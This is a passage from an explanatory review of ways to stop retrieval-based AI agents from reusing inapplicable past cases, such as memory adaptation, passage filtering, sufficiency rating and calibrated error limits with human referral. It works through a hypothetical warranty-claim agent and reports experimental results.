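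The agent can use the retrieved runs in four ways. It can read them as they are, extract a pattern of actions from successes, draw up a plan from successes, or turn failures into warnings. It usually picks the way z with the highest value of

U(z) = r(z) + c·√(log N / n(z))

where r(z) is the average reward from using z on similar past tasks, N is the number of similar tasks consulted, n(z) is how many of them used z, and c is a constant. The second term favours ways that the agent has seldom tried. The reward includes a small penalty for extra model calls.

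Anti-Persistence succeeded 59.9 per cent of the time on average across three models and three sets of tasks, compared with 53.5 per cent for storing only runs, 49.0 per cent for storing only lessons, and 49.3 per cent for storing both. In a more direct test, keeping the guidance for later tasks instead of discarding it lowered success in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points.

Anti-Persistence scored below another method in two of the nine settings, both with the model Gemma-4-31B. On ScienceWorld it scored 54.1 per cent, compared with 56.3 for storing both runs and lessons. On ALFWorld it scored 97.3, compared with 98.0 for Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes reflections on its attempts. Both gaps are small relative to the variation between runs.

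Vetting lessons before storing them had mixed results. On a shopping task, having GPT-5.5 assess each new lesson raised the success rate of the lessons-only design from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But permanently adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. Even vetted lessons may therefore interfere with guidance written for the task, though Wang and colleagues could not estimate the uncertainty of these figures.

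In the seller's case, this design would keep the fact that the three earlier customers had accident cover, which a stored lesson might omit. It might not stop the payment, though. All four ways of using past runs assume those runs are useful, and none lets the agent decide that no retrieved case applies.

### Adapting old memories to the current task

*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* tests MATE, a method for converting old runs into a form that suits the current task. MATE removes outdated instructions, extracts each action with the situation before and after it, rewrites old commands using a fixed list, and then shortens the result to fit a length limit. The test used 134 household tasks and past runs recorded in an older command format.

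| Memory given to the agent | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Old runs, unchanged | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Old runs with updated commands | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| MATE | 81.3% | 93.3% |

The old runs were successful and relevant, yet they made the smaller model fail most of the tasks it could otherwise solve. Updating the commands changed only 19 of 877 lines, and the model then did better than it had without the old runs. With new runs in the current format, the smaller model scored 79.9 per cent when the runs were left unchanged and 76.9 per cent when MATE was used. This suggests that MATE mainly repairs the form of a memory, and the experiment offers little evidence that it detects memories that don't apply.

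That would help a seller that had renamed the fields on its claim sheets, but the three cracked-screen claims are already readable. MATE would show the situation before each payment, including the fact that the earlier customers had cover, but the agent would still have to notice the difference. In the household tasks, this extra information had no clear benefit, as a list of actions alone did about as well, at 79.1 and 91.8 per cent.

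### Filtering what the retriever returns

Three methods from 2023 and 2024 made it common to grade retrieved text before using it. Self-RAG trained a model to decide when to search and to judge whether each passage was relevant and supported its answer. Corrective retrieval used a separate model to grade the passages and searched the web when they were poor. In Chain-of-Note, the model wrote a note on each passage's relevance before answering.

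More recent work also varies how many passages the model receives. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) describes two such methods. Adaptive-k chooses the number from the pattern of similarity scores, and DynamicRAG (2025) trains a reranker by rewarding it when the final answer is good. A reward based on correct decisions could in principle teach a reranker that accident cover matters, if the training data included enough customers without that cover. An ordinary reranker is not trained with this reward, and Amiraz and colleagues found that it can promote the most convincing distractors.

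Iratni and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether it needed two, three or four passages. They compared this with always using five and scored the answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the right answer. These results are for their strongest retriever.

| Passages given to the model | MuSiQue | MultihopRAG | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 0.260 | 0.645 | 0.576 |
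| Predicted number | 0.243 | 0.655 | 0.572 |
| Predicted number, chosen by a language model | 0.283 | 0.666 | 0.625 |

Predicting how many passages to give the model for each question made the answers worse on two of the three sets. The model received fewer distractors, but also fewer of the passages it needed, because the retriever had ranked some of them too low. With another retriever, even using the ideal number for each MuSiQue question did worse than always using five. Asking a language model to choose the passages helped, but when it also chose how many to keep, the MuSiQue score fell to 0.212. The model that wrote the answers was small and old, so newer models may tolerate extra passages better.

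None of this would reliably stop the cracked-screen payment. Retrieving one case instead of three would still leave one inapplicable claim, and a minimum similarity score would keep all three.

Retrieving more cases would reduce wrong approvals but send more claims to a person. If the seller's agent required ten matching outcomes instead of three, it would wrongly approve 34.9 per cent of claims from customers without cover, down from 72.9 per cent. But the retriever ignores cover, so customers who had bought it would also get ten matching approvals only 34.9 per cent of the time. The agent would pass about 65 per cent of all cracked-screen claims to a person, up from 27 per cent.

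### Asking whether the evidence is sufficient

Other checks apply when the agent makes its decision. An instruction to disregard past decisions is easy to add, but in the trials by Yao and colleagues it reduced the label effect without removing it. Marking cases as inapplicable helps only if the agent's decision then depends on those marks. The agent can also abstain when the evidence is too weak.

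Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define retrieved text as sufficient for a question if it supports some plausible answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition to 115 difficult examples and matched the human labels 93 per cent of the time. It did not need the correct answers, so an operator could use a model this way to check live requests.

Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would discard many correct answers. Leading models of the time answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly even when the text was rated insufficient, partly because they had already learned the answers in training. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from the rater's rating and the answering model's confidence in its own answer. The system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. For this they used a cheaper rater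 with 87.8 per cent accuracy.

On HotpotQA, adding the rater's verdict raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers by more than 5 percentage points when it answered about 70 per cent of the questions. Gemma 27B gained more than 10 points at the most cautious settings. On another set, where Gemma answered only 18.4 per cent correctly, the verdict brought no gain. These models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how much current models would gain.

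Under this definition, sufficient text can contain a wrong answer, because the rater has no answer key. A rater could reasonably call three matching approvals sufficient for the answer "pay the claim", though a stricter one might object that they don't show what happens when a customer has no cover. Joren and colleagues favour strictness in their guidance. For example, knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to say where Bob was born. But even a strict rater would need to know that cover matters, which it could learn from the written policy but not from the three claims.

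The problem would be easier to detect if the retrieved cases included a denial. The definition treats text with several plausible answers as insufficient unless it also shows which one fits the question.

### Setting a limit on the error rate

An operator can't tell from a confidence cutoff how many errors will get through. The method in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets the operator set a limit on those errors. In the paper's experiments, one model answers trivia questions and another, the judge, decides whether each answer is right.

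1. The judge gives a verdict from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is at or below a threshold t₁, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, the system searches the web and the judge decides again. The new verdict stands if its uncertainty is at or below a second threshold, t₂.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and flags the answer for a person.

Uncertainty is calculated from p, the probability that the judge assigns to "True":

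U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is highest when p is 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1.

The operator chooses the thresholds with a calibration sample, a set of examples with known right verdicts. Let R be the true error rate among the verdicts that stand, α the highest acceptable rate, and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The aim is

Pr(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose w of the m accepted verdicts in the sample are wrong. The observed error rate w/m could be low by luck, so the method uses an upper bound instead. This bound is the error rate at which a sample of m would contain w or fewer errors with probability δ. The thresholds qualify if the bound is no higher than α.

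With δ at 5 per cent, five errors in 100 accepted verdicts give an upper bound of 10.2 per cent on the error rate, which is too high to support a 5 per cent limit. A sample with no errors would need at least 59 accepted verdicts to support that limit, and 299 for a limit of 1 per cent.

The researchers tested 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. The average error rate stayed within the limit in all of them, but this was often because the judge abstained. The next table shows the share of answers on which one judge, Qwen3-8B, gave a verdict. The "corrected" columns use a stricter calculation.

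| Questions | 10% limit | 10% limit, corrected | 20% limit | 20% limit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% | 1% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 87% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 4% | 0% | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 2% | 0% | 82% | 5% |

The correction matters because the proof covers only thresholds fixed in advance. For their main results, Badshah and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds on the calibration sample and kept the one that accepted the most verdicts, and a pair can pass by luck. Dividing δ by the number of pairs tried restores the guarantee. They argue that this is far stricter than necessary, since neighbouring pairs accept almost the same verdicts.

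The guarantee also assumes that the calibration examples and later requests are independent draws from the same population. A new policy or a change in who makes claims would break this assumption, and a different judge would need a new calibration. When the researchers repeated the web searches about three months later, many of the pages were different, but the error rate remained within the limit.

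The limit also depends on the labels in the calibration sample being correct. In the main experiments, a language model produced these labels by comparing each answer with reference answers, so strictly the limit applies to disagreement with that model. If a seller used its own past decisions as labels, it would certify that the agent repeats those decisions, including any mistakes.

The limit applies to the average error rate across all accepted verdicts, which matters most for inapplicable precedents. In the earlier calculation, the seller's agent decided 730 of 1,000 cracked-screen claims and got about 74 wrong, almost all of them from customers without cover. Used as a calibration sample, those 730 decisions give an upper bound of about 12 per cent on the error rate, so the agent would meet a 15 per cent limit.

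A 5 per cent limit on errors wouldn't help the agent find those customers. It retrieves three matching approvals whether or not the new customer has cover, so its uncertainty is probably similar in both situations. The error rate among accepted cases would then be the same at every threshold, and the agent could meet the limit only by abstaining on everything. Calibrating separately for the two groups would expose the problem, if the seller knew to divide them.

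### Rejected cases, delay and shared blind spots

Even an accurate checker rejects many good decisions when errors are relatively rare. Suppose the seller had a checker that correctly classified 93 per cent of the agent's right decisions and 93 per cent of its wrong ones. Of the 730 decisions, it would stop about 69 wrong ones and 46 right ones, and let 5 wrong ones through. That may be worthwhile for expensive claims, but a person would have to review 115 claims in addition to the 270 the agent already refers.

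A useless checker can also have high overall accuracy. One that ignored cover and accepted all 730 decisions would be right about 90 per cent of them but would stop no errors. The seller should therefore test a checker on near misses and report the share of them it catches separately from the share of good decisions it rejects.

Automatic checks needn't take long. STRATA took 58.7 seconds per task, compared with 52.4 without memory, although it roughly doubled the text the model had to read. Anti-Persistence averaged 9.3 model calls per task, slightly fewer than the 9.5 for storing runs alone. Some confidence scores require much more computation. To calculate them for open models, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question. The longest delays will usually come from claims the agent passes to people.

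A checker that has the same information as the agent may make the same mistake. Badshah and colleagues had a judge review its own first verdict without new evidence. On HotpotQA with a 20 per cent limit, this raised the share of answers it could judge only from 5 to 7 per cent, while adding web search raised it to 74 per cent. Not all of that gain came from the evidence, because giving the judge the search instructions but no search results raised the share to 57 per cent.

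In the cracked-screen case, a second model that read only the new claim and the three approvals could easily accept the same reasoning. It would be more likely to catch the error if it had the warranty terms and the customer's purchase record. With both, a short program could check for accident cover before every payment, without relying on a model to judge whether the past claims were similar enough.
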